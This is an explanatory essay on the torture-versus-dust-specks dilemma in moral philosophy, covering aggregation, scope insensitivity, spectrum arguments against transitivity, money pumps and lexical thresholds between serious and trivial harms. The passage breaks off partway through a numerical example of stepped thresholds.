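# Torture versus dust specks: can enough tiny harms outweigh one terrible harm?

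## What is the dilemma, and how did its first readers answer it?

Torture versus dust specks is a thought experiment about whether a great many tiny harms can outweigh one terrible harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, put it to readers of the blog Overcoming Bias on 30 October 2007, in a post titled *Torture vs. Dust Specks*. He asked them to choose between one person being tortured for fifty years "without hope or rest" and an unimaginably large number of people each getting a speck of dust in the eye. Neither event would happen to the readers themselves. Yudkowsky said he thought the answer was obvious, but did not say which answer he meant.

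The puzzle belongs to an older debate in moral philosophy about aggregation, the combining of harms or benefits to different people into one overall judgement. The simplest method is additive aggregation, which counts n equal harms to n people as n times as bad as one. Classical utilitarians, who judge acts by the total of happiness minus suffering that results, aggregate this way. By this method, if each speck is bad at all, enough specks are worse than the torture. Many people find that conclusion repellent, and the argument since 2007 has been about whether they are right to.

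### The terms of the choice

Yudkowsky looked for the least bad thing that could happen to someone and still count as bad, and chose a dust speck in the eye. The irritation lasts a fraction of a second, barely enough for the person to notice before blinking the speck away.

Readers objected at once that some of the people would be driving, and that a speck at the wrong moment could kill. The original post doesn't explicitly rule out such side effects, but Yudkowsky treated them as excluded, and he repeated the point in the discussion under a later essay, *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008). Anyone who chooses the specks needs this exclusion, because even a minute rate of fatal crashes would cause more deaths than anyone could count. Yudkowsky was less strict about the side effects of the torture. He would allow any lasting consequences up to the size of a moderate galaxy, since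 nothing on that scale would come close to the number of specks.

That number is 3^^^3, in a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised for very large integers. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, and each further arrow means repeating the operation before it:

- 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below

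Evaluation of the tower starts at the top, where two threes give 27 and three give about 7.6 trillion. Four threes give a number with roughly 3.6 trillion digits, far larger than a googol (10^100) or the number of atoms in the observable universe. Five give a number larger than a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol), with more than seven trillion layers still to evaluate.

Yudkowsky later explained that he wanted a number large enough "to make math unnecessary". One commenter supposed that a second of torture is as bad as a billion specks. Fifty years contain about 1.6 billion seconds, so on that assumption the torture equals about 1.6 × 10^18 specks. At a googol specks per second, the total is still only about 10^109, far smaller than even the four-layer tower. No exchange rate that anyone could write out in ordinary digits would change the result, so a reader who picks the specks has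 to reject some part of the adding itself.

### The debate in the comments

Most of the early commenters chose the specks. After 26 comments, Robin Hanson, the George Mason University economist who ran the blog, wrote that torture was the obvious answer, all else being equal. He added that he was fairly sure Yudkowsky, a main contributor to the blog, thought so too.

Other readers argued for that verdict. In one of the better arguments, each of the 3^^^3 people faces either a certain speck or one chance in 3^^^3 of fifty years' torture. Most people would blink once more than usual to keep a speck out of their eye, yet the moment of inattention must raise their risk of being captured and tortured by a sadist by more than one in 3^^^3. Since people already accept a greater risk of torture to avoid a speck, each of them ought to prefer the gamble. A critic replied that somebody is certain to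 be tortured, however small each person's risk. That is true, but it doesn't refute the claim about what each person would choose in advance. The argument doesn't settle whether a risk worth taking for everyone beforehand justifies the whole loss falling on one person.

Many readers declined to choose. Yudkowsky complained that they were finding interesting ways to avoid the question, and he wrote a follow-up post, "A Case Study of Motivated Continuation". By motivated continuation he meant prolonging an inquiry because the answer in view is unwelcome. He advised settling on an interim best guess and continuing to think from there. One commenter still refused to choose, arguing that human judgement is untrustworthy about such numbers and that nobody actually has to make this choice. Yudkowsky answered that people always have reason to mistrust their judgement and must act anyway. He compared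 the puzzle to an input that crashes a computer program, and said a programmer should fix the bug even if no user would ever type that input. The commenter accepted that the puzzle revealed a flaw but saw no reason why adjusting one's preferences for an impossible case would improve them for real ones. This objection seems fair for practical decisions but is less convincing for principles, because a principle about all harms also applies to the harms in this puzzle.

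Yudkowsky then revealed that he agreed with Hanson. He wrote that the main instinct behind choosing the specks was scope insensitivity, the tendency for people's concern to grow far more slowly than the number affected.

The sharpest dissent came from Paul Gowder, a lawyer and political theorist, who thought torture was simply wicked and said that the "obvious" answer rested on three assumptions. The first is that pleasure and pain can be added up without difficulty across times, places and people. The second is that all kinds of pleasure and pain lie on one scale, so that enough of any kind can match a given amount of any other. The third is that people ought to bring about the world with more pleasure and less pain. Gowder suspected that almost no one who had thought about the matter accepted all three. That was too strong, since the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held something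 close to all of them. But the argument that enough tiny harms can outweigh torture does need some version of each.

He challenged the first assumption by comparing a hundred slaps given to a hundred people, which are a series of slaps, with a hundred slaps given to one person, which are a beating. This counts against an argument that several commenters used, in which the reader faces the same choice a billion times, picks the specks each time, and leaves everybody with ruined eyes. Yudkowsky held that a choice that is wrong when repeated is also wrong when made once. But if harm to one person grows faster than the number of specks in that person's eye, the repeated case includes an injury that the original does not.

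When the discussion turned to unwilling nipple piercings, Gowder conceded that some number of them would add up to fifty years of torture, though perhaps a larger number than the Earth could support, and he wondered why the specks felt different. If piercings inflicted on different people can outweigh a torture, then harms to different people do sum, at least sometimes, and the objection narrows to the claim that specks are too slight to count.

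### Does scope insensitivity explain the preference for specks?

The evidence for scope insensitivity comes mostly from surveys of what people would pay for a good cause. In *Scope Insensitivity*, Yudkowsky described a study in which researchers asked three groups what they would give to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The groups offered $80, $78 and $88 respectively. In another study, people in four states of the American West would pay only 28% more to protect 57 wilderness areas than to protect one. In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky added an experiment by two Israeli psychologists, who asked for contributions towards a life-saving treatment for either one sick child or the group of eight to which the child belonged. The sum needed was the same in both cases, but people gave much more to the single child.

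One commenter replied that the diagnosis assumes people were trying to add up the harms and failed. In ordinary life, people shrug off a small enough harm, and it does not become a wrong just because many others shrug it off too. The studies also differ from the dilemma in that nobody disputes that saving 200,000 birds is better than saving 2,000, so the flat payments look like a mistake by the givers' own standards. Each participant in the bird study saw only one of the three figures, so nobody knowingly put a price of $8 on the extra 198,000 birds, whereas Yudkowsky's readers had the number explained to them and still chose the specks.

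The studies do give us reason to distrust the intuition that the specks are the milder option. People who barely distinguish 2,000 birds from 200,000 will register 3^^^3 only as "very many", so the specks would feel milder whether or not they were. But this doesn't yet show that we should add the small harms together.

Yudkowsky relied on a separate argument for that in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*. If one child's recovery were worth less because seven other children also needed help, the billions of children elsewhere in the world should already have made it worthless. If the value of saving a life does not depend on how many other lives exist far away, each further life saved adds the same amount. This is a good argument for adding lives to lives and specks to specks, but it does less to show that specks and torture lie on a single scale, which was Gowder's second assumption.

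Gowder also questioned whether anyone can use the principle of maximising welfare to overrule people's intuition about this case, if the best support for the principle is that it fits their intuitions about particular cases. Yudkowsky accepted that moral argument can only start from intuitions. He thought that people should reflect and use some intuitions to correct others, and that first impressions about quantities no longer deserved trust. Both men were therefore arguing from intuitions, but they disagreed about which ones to revise.

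### Rounding the speck to zero

A popular defence of choosing the specks was that each one counts for nothing, because eyes deal with dust all day and nobody would remember the speck the next day. The total harm would then also be nothing, since 3^^^3 times zero is zero.

The arithmetic is sound, but the defence changes the case, because Yudkowsky had defined the speck as the smallest thing that is still bad. A reader who thinks a speck of dust isn't bad at all can substitute a slightly worse irritation and face the same problem. One commenter who rounded the speck down to zero admitted that the rounding had to stop somewhere and that he could not say where.

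Yudkowsky asked those who chose the specks whether they would pay a penny to prevent all 3^^^3 of them. Some said no, which was at least consistent. Others said yes, which means that the specks do count for something. One of these added that no sum would be too much to pay to prevent the torture. The penny question therefore rules out, for most people, the view that the specks count for nothing, but it doesn't force them to choose torture. They can still hold that preventing all the specks is worth more than a penny and less than preventing a torture.

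### Would the people with specks agree to them?

If asked privately, almost anyone would accept a speck in the eye to spare a stranger fifty years of torture. Choosing the torture therefore means acting on behalf of people who would be horrified to learn of it. Some commenters argued that if each of the 3^^^3 people cares even slightly more about the victim than about the speck, the sum of everyone's preferences favours the specks by an enormous margin.

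The difficulty is that many decent people would also accept a broken finger to save someone from fifty years of torture. If each person's willingness were enough, it would be right to break a finger on every one of 3^^^3 people to save one victim, and the sum of their preferences would support it. That is far harder to believe. Each person has agreed to one broken finger in exchange for one rescue, but the policy breaks 3^^^3 fingers for that same rescue.

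Not everyone would agree to the speck, either. If only one person in a googol refused, the refusers would still far outnumber the atoms in the universe. A commenter who defended the specks in terms of rights, which people may waive, said she had too little sympathy for such refusers to protect them. That may be reasonable, but it relies on the speck being trivial, not on consent. Consent could also support either side, since another commenter volunteered to be the one tortured.

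### Can small harms add up to a ceiling?

A more technical reply grants that every speck is bad and that more specks are always worse, but denies that the total grows without limit. One commenter gave an example. Let T be the number of people tortured and S the number who get specks, and let the overall badness be

D = 10T/(T + 1) + S/(S + 1).

One torture and no specks score 10 × 1/2 = 5. One speck scores 0.5, nine score 0.9, and 3^^^3 score just under 1. So the torture ranks as worse than any number of specks, and the ranking is consistent. Another commenter proposed ordering harms from worst to least bad and weighting the nth by 1/n². Those weights never sum to more than about 1.64, so all the specks together are less than twice as bad as one.

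The idea of a limit has some independent support. Several readers argued that a person whose scale of good and bad has no limit is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Others answered that this argument depends on disputed assumptions about infinite plans. Even if there must be a limit, the total harm of the specks need not level off below the harm of one torture. Yudkowsky pointed out that for 3^^^3 specks to stay below that level, the curve of total harm against number of specks would have to be almost perfectly flat. A critic objected that choosing such a curve assumes the conclusion. The reply was that any formula will favour one option or the other, and that choosing one without a limit assumes just as much.

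The more damaging objection is that a ceiling makes the badness of one person's speck depend on how many other people have specks. With this formula the nth speck adds 1/(n(n + 1)) to the total, so the first adds 0.5 and the millionth adds about a trillionth, although the millionth person feels exactly what the first one felt. One commenter imagined a sealed box in the next galaxy holding a googol people who already have dust in their eyes. Nobody here can affect them, yet under the formula, learning of the box would make it almost pointless to spare anyone here a speck. Yudkowsky's argument about the children relies on the premise that the badness of a harm to one person doesn't depend on how many others are harmed, and this premise is difficult to give up.

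The torture half of the formula has an even worse problem. A fifth torture adds 10/30, or 0.33, which is less than the 0.5 for a first speck. Someone who knew that four people were already being tortured would therefore have to prefer the torture of a fifth to one speck in one eye. A defender can fix this by letting tortures add in full and capping only the specks, as in D = 5T + S/(S + 1). But the strangers' specks still matter, and the defender must now explain why one kind of harm adds up and the other does not. Philosophers who propose a threshold between serious and trivial harms have tried to explain this.

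### The 2012 survey

During the original debate Hanson said he was disturbed to find himself and Yudkowsky in the minority, though comforted that they seemed to know decision theory better than most, and he suggested collecting figures on who took which side. Something of the kind came five years later. LessWrong, the community site that grew out of Yudkowsky's posts, included the dilemma in its 2012 survey of readers, which drew 1,195 responses. The published breakdown covers 1,183 of them:

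| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dust specks | 435 | 36.8% |
| Torture | 261 | 22.1% |
| Not sure | 225 | 19.0% |
| Did not understand the question | 22 | 1.9% |
| No answer | 240 | 20.3% |

Among those who picked a side, about five in eight chose the specks. The respondents were readers who came across the survey and chose to fill it in. About 89% were men, their average age was about 28, and a quarter had read nearly all of Yudkowsky's main series of essays. Around 62% called themselves consequentialists, meaning that they judge acts by their outcomes alone. Their answers therefore don't show what the public thinks. If anything, one would expect this group to lean towards Yudkowsky's answer, which makes the lead for the specks more interesting than it would be elsewhere.

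Answers varied with moral theory. A reader who cross-tabulated the data found that 41% of 560 consequentialists chose the specks, compared with 65% of 116 virtue ethicists, who start from good character, and 67% of 36 deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results. The totals include undecided respondents, so not all of the other 59% of consequentialists chose torture. A separate analysis of 636 respondents posted on the site, *LessWrong survey results: do ethical theories affect behavior?*, also found that consequentialists were more likely than the other two groups to choose torture. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The percentage for deontologists is unreliable because there were so few of them. The figure for consequentialists comes from a larger sample, and it suggests that many people who care only about outcomes do not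 rank them by adding up the harms.

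## Does a chain of small steps show that enough specks are worse than torture?

People who refuse to add up harms still have to compare them. In his January 2008 essay "Circular Altruism", Yudkowsky made an argument that relies only on such comparisons, and he reduced the number of people who get specks from 3^^^3 to a googolplex.

Yudkowsky began with a choice between one person being tortured for fifty years and a googol people each being tortured for fifty years minus one second. Nearly everyone would say that the googol tortures are worse. He then compared those googol people with a googol times as many, each tortured for slightly less time. The larger group's torture again seems worse. He repeated the step, gradually reducing the discomfort as well, until he reached a googolplex people with one speck each. If every step made things worse, the specks must be worse than the torture.

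A googolplex is large enough for a chain of 10^98 steps (its exponent, 10^100, divided by 100), even if each step multiplies the number of victims by a googol. Shortening the torture by one second at a time takes only about 1.58 billion steps, which gives about 10^(1.58 × 10^11) people by the time the torture lasts just a moment. Even if it took another trillion steps to turn a second of torture into a speck, the total would rise only to about 10^(10^14) people.

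Anyone who accepts every step and still chooses the specks over the torture has circular preferences. Yudkowsky compared such a person to someone who drives from San Jose to San Francisco to Oakland and back to San Jose, and who may enjoy the drive but makes no progress.

### What the chain assumes

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a spectrum argument. The writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, reduced it to two premises:

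- Replacement: making a harm slightly milder while inflicting it on vastly more people makes things worse.
- Transitivity: when one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, the first must be worse than the third.

His own example uses hot water. Suppose being boiled in water at 200 degrees is torture. A hundred people in water at 199.99 degrees would be worse, and 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees worse still. If water at 110 degrees is only uncomfortable, the chain reaches that temperature after 9,000 steps, with 10^18,000 people in the water. The premises concern only which of two outcomes is worse, so nobody has to say how many specks equal a second of torture.

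Yudkowsky also assumed, without saying so, that torture and specks lie on one connected scale, so that a finite number of small steps leads from one to the other. The philosophers Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve had challenged this assumption in an earlier version of the argument. The steps might shrink along the way, as in Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. If each step covers half the remaining distance to some moderate level of pain, the chain can go on for ever without passing that level. Erik Carlson replied in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* that the problem disappears if every step is the same size, and that people can probably tell apart only a finite number of pain levels anyway. Yudkowsky's one-second cuts are all the same size, so his chain does get from fifty years down to a second. Getting from a second of agony to a speck depends more on the unstated assumption,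 because it involves different levels of discomfort, and perhaps different kinds.

### The same chain as an argument against transitivity

The philosophers who developed this argument did so before the blog debate and drew a different conclusion. Stuart Rachels (1998) started with one year of excruciating agony, then moved to 100 years of slightly milder pain, then to 10,000 years of still milder pain. After 25 steps, the chain reaches 10^50 years of mild pain. Each step seems to make things worse, yet Rachels held that the mild pain is better than the year of agony. He concluded that "better than" is not transitive, reasoning that pains of enormously different intensity differ in kind.

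Larry Temkin had published a similar chain in 1996, crediting Rachels with the original idea. It ran from two years of torture, through four years of slightly less intense torture, to a very long life with a hangnail. *Rethinking the Good* (Temkin 2014), an article introducing his 2012 book of the same name, describes two questions he puts to audiences. He first asks whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain, or one slightly less intense for two, three or five times as long. He then asks them to compare two very long lives. One has fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, which the victim afterwards forgets. The other has sixteen bites a month and no torture. He estimates that over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked prefer the shorter pain in the first case and the extra bite in the second, however long the lives last.

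These answers conflict. In the first, people are willing to trade severity against quantity when two harms are close in severity, but in the second they refuse to when the harms are far apart. If they apply the first answer all the way down a chain of pains, then by Transitivity they must prefer the torture to the extra bites.

Yudkowsky kept Transitivity and the small trades, so he had to accept that enough specks are worse than torture. Temkin used the chain to question Transitivity. For years he said that such arguments gave good reason to reject it, but he now thinks this was too strong. He thinks all three claims are very hard to give up but cannot all be true. He compares himself to a juggler who must let one of several fragile balls drop but lunges to save each one as it falls.

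A chain within a single life is hard to judge because nobody can imagine 10^50 years of anything. Temkin's book also contains a chain across different people, which is closer to the specks case. It starts with curing one young person of a terminal illness, moves to curing more people of something slightly less bad, such as quadriplegia, and ends with curing a vast number of headaches. In *Vaulting Intuition*, a critical review of the book, Voorhoeve (2013) complained that Temkin gave no evidence that most people share his judgements about this case. In the only relevant study Voorhoeve knew of, only a minority of respondents endorsed both the aggregation and the refusal to aggregate that produce the conflict.

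### How "worse than" could go in a circle

A simple rule shows how a cycle might arise without an arithmetic error. Severity runs from 0 to 100. If one harm is more than twice as severe as another, it is worse no matter how many people suffer each. Otherwise, the outcome with the larger total (number of people times severity) is worse.

| Outcome | People | Severity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | 100 |
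| B | 1,000 | 60 | 60,000 |
| C | 1,000,000 | 35 | 35,000,000 |

B is worse than A, because the severities are close and B's total is larger. C is worse than B for the same reason. But A is worse than C, because A's severity of 100 is more than twice C's severity of 35, so the totals no longer count.

Temkin explains such cycles by distinguishing two accounts of value. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on what it contains. Each outcome then has its own score, and "better than" is transitive because "has a higher score than" is. On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter in judging an outcome can change with the alternative it is compared to. Quantity may decide a comparison between two similar pains but barely matter in one between torture and mosquito bites. A series of judgements could then form a cycle even if each one is correct.

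Rejecting transitivity would have serious consequences for how we make choices. A buyer choosing among seven cars can compare two at a time, discard the worse one each time, and find the best car in six comparisons. This works only if no discarded car is better than the final winner. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, also assumes transitivity.

Voorhoeve doubts that we must give up Transitivity even if the relevant factors do change. He argues that curing billions of people of a slight ailment while someone is left to die is a different outcome from curing them when nobody's life is at stake. Once the descriptions include that difference, the apparent cycle involves more outcomes than it seemed to, and they can be ranked in a consistent order. In the original dilemma, this would allow someone to choose the specks and keep Transitivity, though it doesn't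 show that the choice is right.

### Money pumps

The best-known objection to circular preferences is that they can be exploited. Suppose an official must allow one of three disasters: the torture (T), some outcome from the middle of the chain (M) or the specks (S). The official thinks M worse than T, S worse than M, and T worse than S. Things currently stand at T. A trader makes three offers:

1. For a penny, swap T for S. The official accepts, since T is worse than S.
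2. For a penny, swap S for M. The official accepts, since S is worse than M.
3. For a penny, swap M for T. The official accepts, since M is worse than T.

The torture will go ahead as before, and the official has lost three pennies. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) gives a version of the story in which a corrupt dean charges a new professor $20 for each swap between three contracts. After three swaps, the professor has the original contract back and has lost $60.

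An obvious reply is that the official could see what was coming and refuse the first offer. Philosophers had earlier designed a pump that works on people who plan ahead by reasoning backwards from the last choice. But such reasoning assumes that people would go on trusting their own rationality even after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, built a pump that doesn't need this assumption. Another reply is that the official could adopt and stick to a policy of never completing such a cycle. Bentham's Bulldog objects that whether to swap one outcome for another would then depend on how the official came to have the first, or on what offers might follow, and neither seems relevant to which outcome is worse.

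Several people on opposite sides of the wider debate think the pump proves little. Temkin denies that being open to exploitation is enough to make someone irrational, and Voorhoeve, who defends Transitivity, agrees. The pump also concerns the cost of acting on certain preferences, while the dispute is about which outcomes are worse, and an official with true beliefs about that might lose money by acting on them.

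Voorhoeve's own case for Transitivity seems stronger. If each of three options is worse than one of the others, anyone who wants to avoid choosing something worse than an available alternative can't choose any of them. Yudkowsky's readers wouldn't face this problem, because they had only two options, but someone offered the whole chain would. Bentham's Bulldog adds an argument about packages. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, and compare the package of A and B with the package of B and C. If we pair A with B and B with C, the first package is better in both parts. If we pair B with B and A with C, the second package is better in one part and equal in the other. So each package is better than the other. Temkin could reply that if value is comparative, we shouldn't expect to rank packages part by part, but then he would have to give up a second very plausible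 principle to keep rejecting Transitivity.

### A sharp change remains without transitivity

Rejecting Transitivity might still be justified, despite its drawbacks, if it let people accept every small step and choose the specks. But Theron Pummer (2017) argued in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity* that rejecting it leaves much of the original problem in place.

Pummer's argument is about the duration of pain, but the same reasoning applies to numbers of people. We can compare each level of pain directly with a single fifty-year torture, rather than with the level next to it. At the top of the scale, some number of victims is certainly worse, since two such tortures are worse than one. At the bottom, according to those who choose the specks, no number is worse. So if we go down the scale in small steps, there must be a level at which enough victims would be worse than the torture, and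 another just below it at which no number would be, not even 3^^^3. This reasoning doesn't rely on transitivity. The rule in the table has such a jump just below a severity of 50. A million victims at 50 outweigh one victim at 100, but no number of victims at 49 does.

Pummer calls this hypersensitivity. He argues that anyone who finds it implausible between neighbours should find it implausible here too. If enough extra suffering can make up for a slight drop in intensity when two pains are compared with each other, it should also do so when both are compared with a third. A follower of Temkin can answer that different factors matter in different comparisons, so the jump occurs where severity becomes the deciding factor. That answer is coherent, but someone who accepts a jump could instead place it between two neighbours, rejecting Replacement there and keeping Transitivity. This seems a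 less drastic way to defend choosing the specks.

Pummer thinks the chain gives at most weak reason to reject Transitivity, but he does not endorse the torture. He finds every response to the chain badly counterintuitive.

### Vagueness and incomparability

Many people first think the chain is a trick like the ancient sorites paradox. In one version of that paradox, 1,000 people stand in a line, each a millimetre shorter than the last. The first is 2.5 metres tall, which is certainly tall. A millimetre can't make the difference between tall and not tall, so the last person, at about 1.5 metres, must be tall as well. The argument has clearly gone wrong, and the usual explanation is that "tall" is vague.

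Temkin and Rachels reply that their argument has a different form, because "better than" relates two things, whereas "tall" describes one. Teruji Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, showed that vagueness can still undermine an argument of that form. In Thomas's example, one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. If we repeatedly make an ecstatic pleasure slightly weaker and twice as long, each new pleasure seems to outdo the one before. Because "outdoes" is transitive, a barely noticeable pleasure at the end should then outdo the ecstatic one at the start. It can't, because it isn't ecstatic for even a moment. "Outdoes" relates two things, as "better than" does, yet the fault plainly lies in the vague word "ecstatic".

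One theory of vagueness counts a statement as true only if it holds on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. Some step in Thomas's chain fails on each of these ways, but not always the same step. So it is true that some step fails, but not true of any particular step that it fails. If "worse than" is vague in this way, Replacement could fail somewhere between torture and specks without failing at any point that anyone could identify.

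This makes a dividing line easier to defend for those whose view requires one, but it is not evidence that the line exists. Thomas leaves open whether vagueness best explains what goes wrong in any particular spectrum argument about value. Pummer also points out that nobody who understands the word "bald" could think a head with one hair is not bald, whereas many people who understand "worse than" accept that enough mild pain is worse than torture.

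A related proposal is that some neighbours in the chain cannot be ranked. Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, suggested that rational people may regard some options as incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. The chain then breaks, because one of its steps is no longer a change for the worse. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, found that the incommensurability or vagueness must be "radical" to block the argument in its usual form. In an ordinary hard comparison, someone may be unable to rank two jobs, but a large enough pay rise in one would settle the matter. For the chain to break, no increase in the number of victims could settle the comparison, even though the two pains are almost identical.

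### Which intuitions should give way?

Voorhoeve suspects that the circle arises because, when two options are nearly alike in one respect, people tend to focus on the other respect and give the similar one too little weight. Neighbouring pains in the chain are nearly alike in intensity, so people focus on duration and judge the longer pain worse. When they compare torture with mosquito bites, they focus on the difference in intensity and give duration little weight. This shift in focus could produce a circle even if nothing about the pains justified it. Voorhoeve claims only that at least one of the judgements is suspect, without claiming to know which is mistaken.

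Temkin asked in reply whether Voorhoeve would really choose pain of −596 for four years over pain of −597 for two. Voorhoeve answered that with steps this small, the pain would have to last longer than the age of the universe before it became mild. For the chain to fit into a human life, the steps must be larger, and preferring the shorter, more intense pain could then well be an error. Temkin had suggested that seven steps might be enough to get from one year of torture to 128 years of mosquito bites, but he gave no examples of the pains in between.

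This diagnosis weakens Yudkowsky's chain less. A person who gave severity only a billionth of its proper weight would still judge each step correctly when the number of victims grows by a factor of a googol, provided that numbers can make up for severity at all. Scope insensitivity casts doubt on the final comparison between the specks and the torture. The known biases therefore give Yudkowsky's argument some support, but they don't settle whether numbers can always make up for severity.

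Readers disputed this after the 2026 post, and a follow-up, *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, responded two days later. A reader called Raph had argued that Replacement assumes the conclusion, because it seems obvious only to someone who already thinks that all suffering fits on one numerical scale. The follow-up replied that the argument doesn't require measuring pain. Each step could instead reduce the weight crushing a person's body by a ten-thousandth of a gram and multiply the number of victims by 100,000. This answers the point about measurement. Raph could still say that a person who doubts the conclusion has a reason to doubt one of the steps, though the same is true of any valid argument with an unwelcome conclusion.

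Another reader, Avi Parrack, offered a counterexample from physics. If you warm a thimble of water imperceptibly and add 100,000 times as many molecules, the thimble holds more water. But if you repeat this often enough, the water boils away and the thimble is empty. Bentham's Bulldog replied that boiling is a process that a small change can trigger, whereas the badness of pain is not a triggered effect. But pain might have something like a boiling point. A commenter on the original post thought that the brain sorts pain into a handful of distinct states, and compared the worst of them to a bridge that collapses under one ton too many. If that is right, the scale has a gap, and one of the "small" steps is large. It would still take a further argument to show that no number of pains below the gap could be as bad as one above it, just as a collapsed bridge is not obviously worse than any number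 of strained ones.

Varying the duration of pains offers a way around such gaps. Bentham's Bulldog starts with a ten-minute pain just above the supposed dividing line and replaces it with 100,000 equally intense pains, each lasting one second less. He then does the same to each new pain, and after 599 steps there are 10^2,995 pains of one second each. Finally, he replaces each of these with a great many ten-minute pains just below the line. Anyone who thinks that the milder pains can never outweigh the original one must say which replacement failed to make things worse, either one that shortened the pains by a second or the last one, which made them slightly milder but far longer and more numerous.

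His last argument is that we should trust principles over cases. If our intuitions are right 90% of the time, a true principle that covers a hundred cases will seem wrong in about ten of them, so one clash with intuition is weak evidence against it. This is a fair reason not to reject Replacement merely because of the specks, but a weaker reason to think that Replacement has no exceptions. The chain argument fails if even one step among billions does not make things worse, and a principle with a single exception would look true in almost every case anyone checked.

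## Can a threshold between serious and trivial harms justify choosing the specks?

Anyone who keeps Transitivity and still chooses the specks has to reject Replacement somewhere on the scale, and needs a reason for rejecting it there. One possible reason is that there is a lexical threshold, a level of severity such that one harm above it is worse than any number of harms below it. Mathematicians call a scale with such a threshold non-Archimedean.

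A threshold between serious and trivial harms concerns which outcome is worse, and would apply even if the torture and the specks were accidents that nobody could prevent. People often confuse it with limited aggregation, the view that we may add up weaker claims against a stronger one only if they are close enough to it in strength. Limited aggregation usually concerns whom an agent should help. Horton (2021), in *Partial aggregation in ethics*, calls the two kinds of view "axiological" and "purely deontic" respectively, and finds problems with both. Someone could accept that 3^^^3 specks are the worse outcome and still think it wrong to abandon a person to torture in order to prevent them.

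### Does extreme suffering differ in kind?

Many of Yudkowsky's readers thought such a threshold could justify choosing the specks. One, Ben, wrote that a dust mote scored zero on his scale of torture and that torture didn't fit on his scale of dust motes. He felt he was being asked how many biscuits equal one steak, then accused of scope insensitivity for saying that no number did. Another commenter mocked the idea that ten people's perceptions of light pink add up to one person's perception of dark red, even though a continuous scale connects the two colours.

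Two deaths are worse than one even though nobody feels both, so harms to different people can add up without their experiences merging. The same could be true of the specks, even though nobody feels all 3^^^3 of them. The colour example shows only that the specks never become a torture, which leaves open whether together they could be as bad as one.

In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that we normally accept that a pleasure is worth some suffering if the person who has both thinks so, but that this test fails when the suffering is so bad that the sufferer thinks nothing could make up for it. Someone in ecstasy might think their pleasure could make up for any suffering. When the two judgments conflict, Vinding sides with whoever is worst off. His examples include Dax Cowart, who lost his father and much of his skin in a gas explosion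 in 1973. Doctors treated Cowart for ten months against his will. He later earned a law degree, married and considered himself happy, but still said he would rather have died than gone through the treatment.

Cowart was comparing his pain with his own later happiness, so his verdict doesn't directly show how that pain compares with mild pains in other people. Vinding thinks that no number of pinpricks could outweigh a torture, which requires that further comparison. The sufferer's verdict is also a poor guide to such comparisons, because a person in agony might beg for it to stop even if two others had to suffer the same agony instead, and we wouldn't conclude that one agony is worse than two.

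### A trillion people just below the line

A commenter called Unknown made the best-known objection to thresholds in the blog debate. Suppose pain of 1,525,123 degrees lies just above the threshold and pain of 1,525,122 degrees just below it. The threshold would then imply that it is better for a trillion people to suffer the lesser pain for a trillion years than for one person to suffer the greater pain for a single year.

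Unknown admitted that people who add up harms also face a boundary, since some exact number of specks must equal the torture. But at that boundary, one speck more or less changes the total by only one speck, whereas at the threshold between serious and trivial harms, one degree of pain matters more than 10^24 years of suffering.

Vinding accepts this kind of conclusion. He uses "black" for suffering that the sufferer thinks nothing could outweigh, and "red" for intense suffering that falls short of this. In theory, he says, a split second of black suffering is worse than red suffering of any length. He adds that real pain fluctuates and becomes harder to bear over time, so anyone who suffered intensely for long enough would almost certainly reach black suffering. Our horror at the trillion years may therefore be partly horror at black suffering, which the example excludes. This explains some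 of the resistance, but the example could be changed to an hour-long ordeal, with more people to compensate.

Raph, the reader who objected to Replacement, suggested that the line falls naturally where pain becomes unbearable and the sufferer would do anything to stop it. In *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, Bentham's Bulldog replied that a quintillionth of a degree might separate bearable from unbearable heat, and that something as irrelevant as the colour of the lighting might push a person past that point. A defender could say that lighting is relevant if it makes a pain unbearable, because it has made the experience worse, but it has made the experience only slightly worse.

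Others prefer a blurred boundary. One commenter pointed out that people break at different points under torture, so any substantial period of it carries some chance of ruining a life. The expected harm then changes smoothly with the length of the torture, even if each victim has a sharp breaking point. This is a good answer when comparing a day of torture with a year. But if even the mildest harm carries some chance of ruining a life, so does a speck, and among 3^^^3 people even a minute chance would ruin countless lives. To justify choosing the specks, the chance must reach exactly zero somewhere above them, and the same objection applies at that point.

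A cleverer defence replaces the one large gap with many small ones. Suppose n harms at a given level have a total badness of c × n/(n + 1), which approaches c as n grows but never reaches it. Let c be 100 at the top level and fall by a fifth at each level below, to 80, 64, 51.2 and 40.96.

- One harm at the top level scores 50, and two at the next level score 53.3. Enough of the milder harms can therefore outweigh a single worse one, and this holds at every step down.
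- Five harms at the top level score 83.3, which no number of harms at the next level can match.
- Four levels down, the limit is 40.96, so no number of harms there can outweigh even one at the top.

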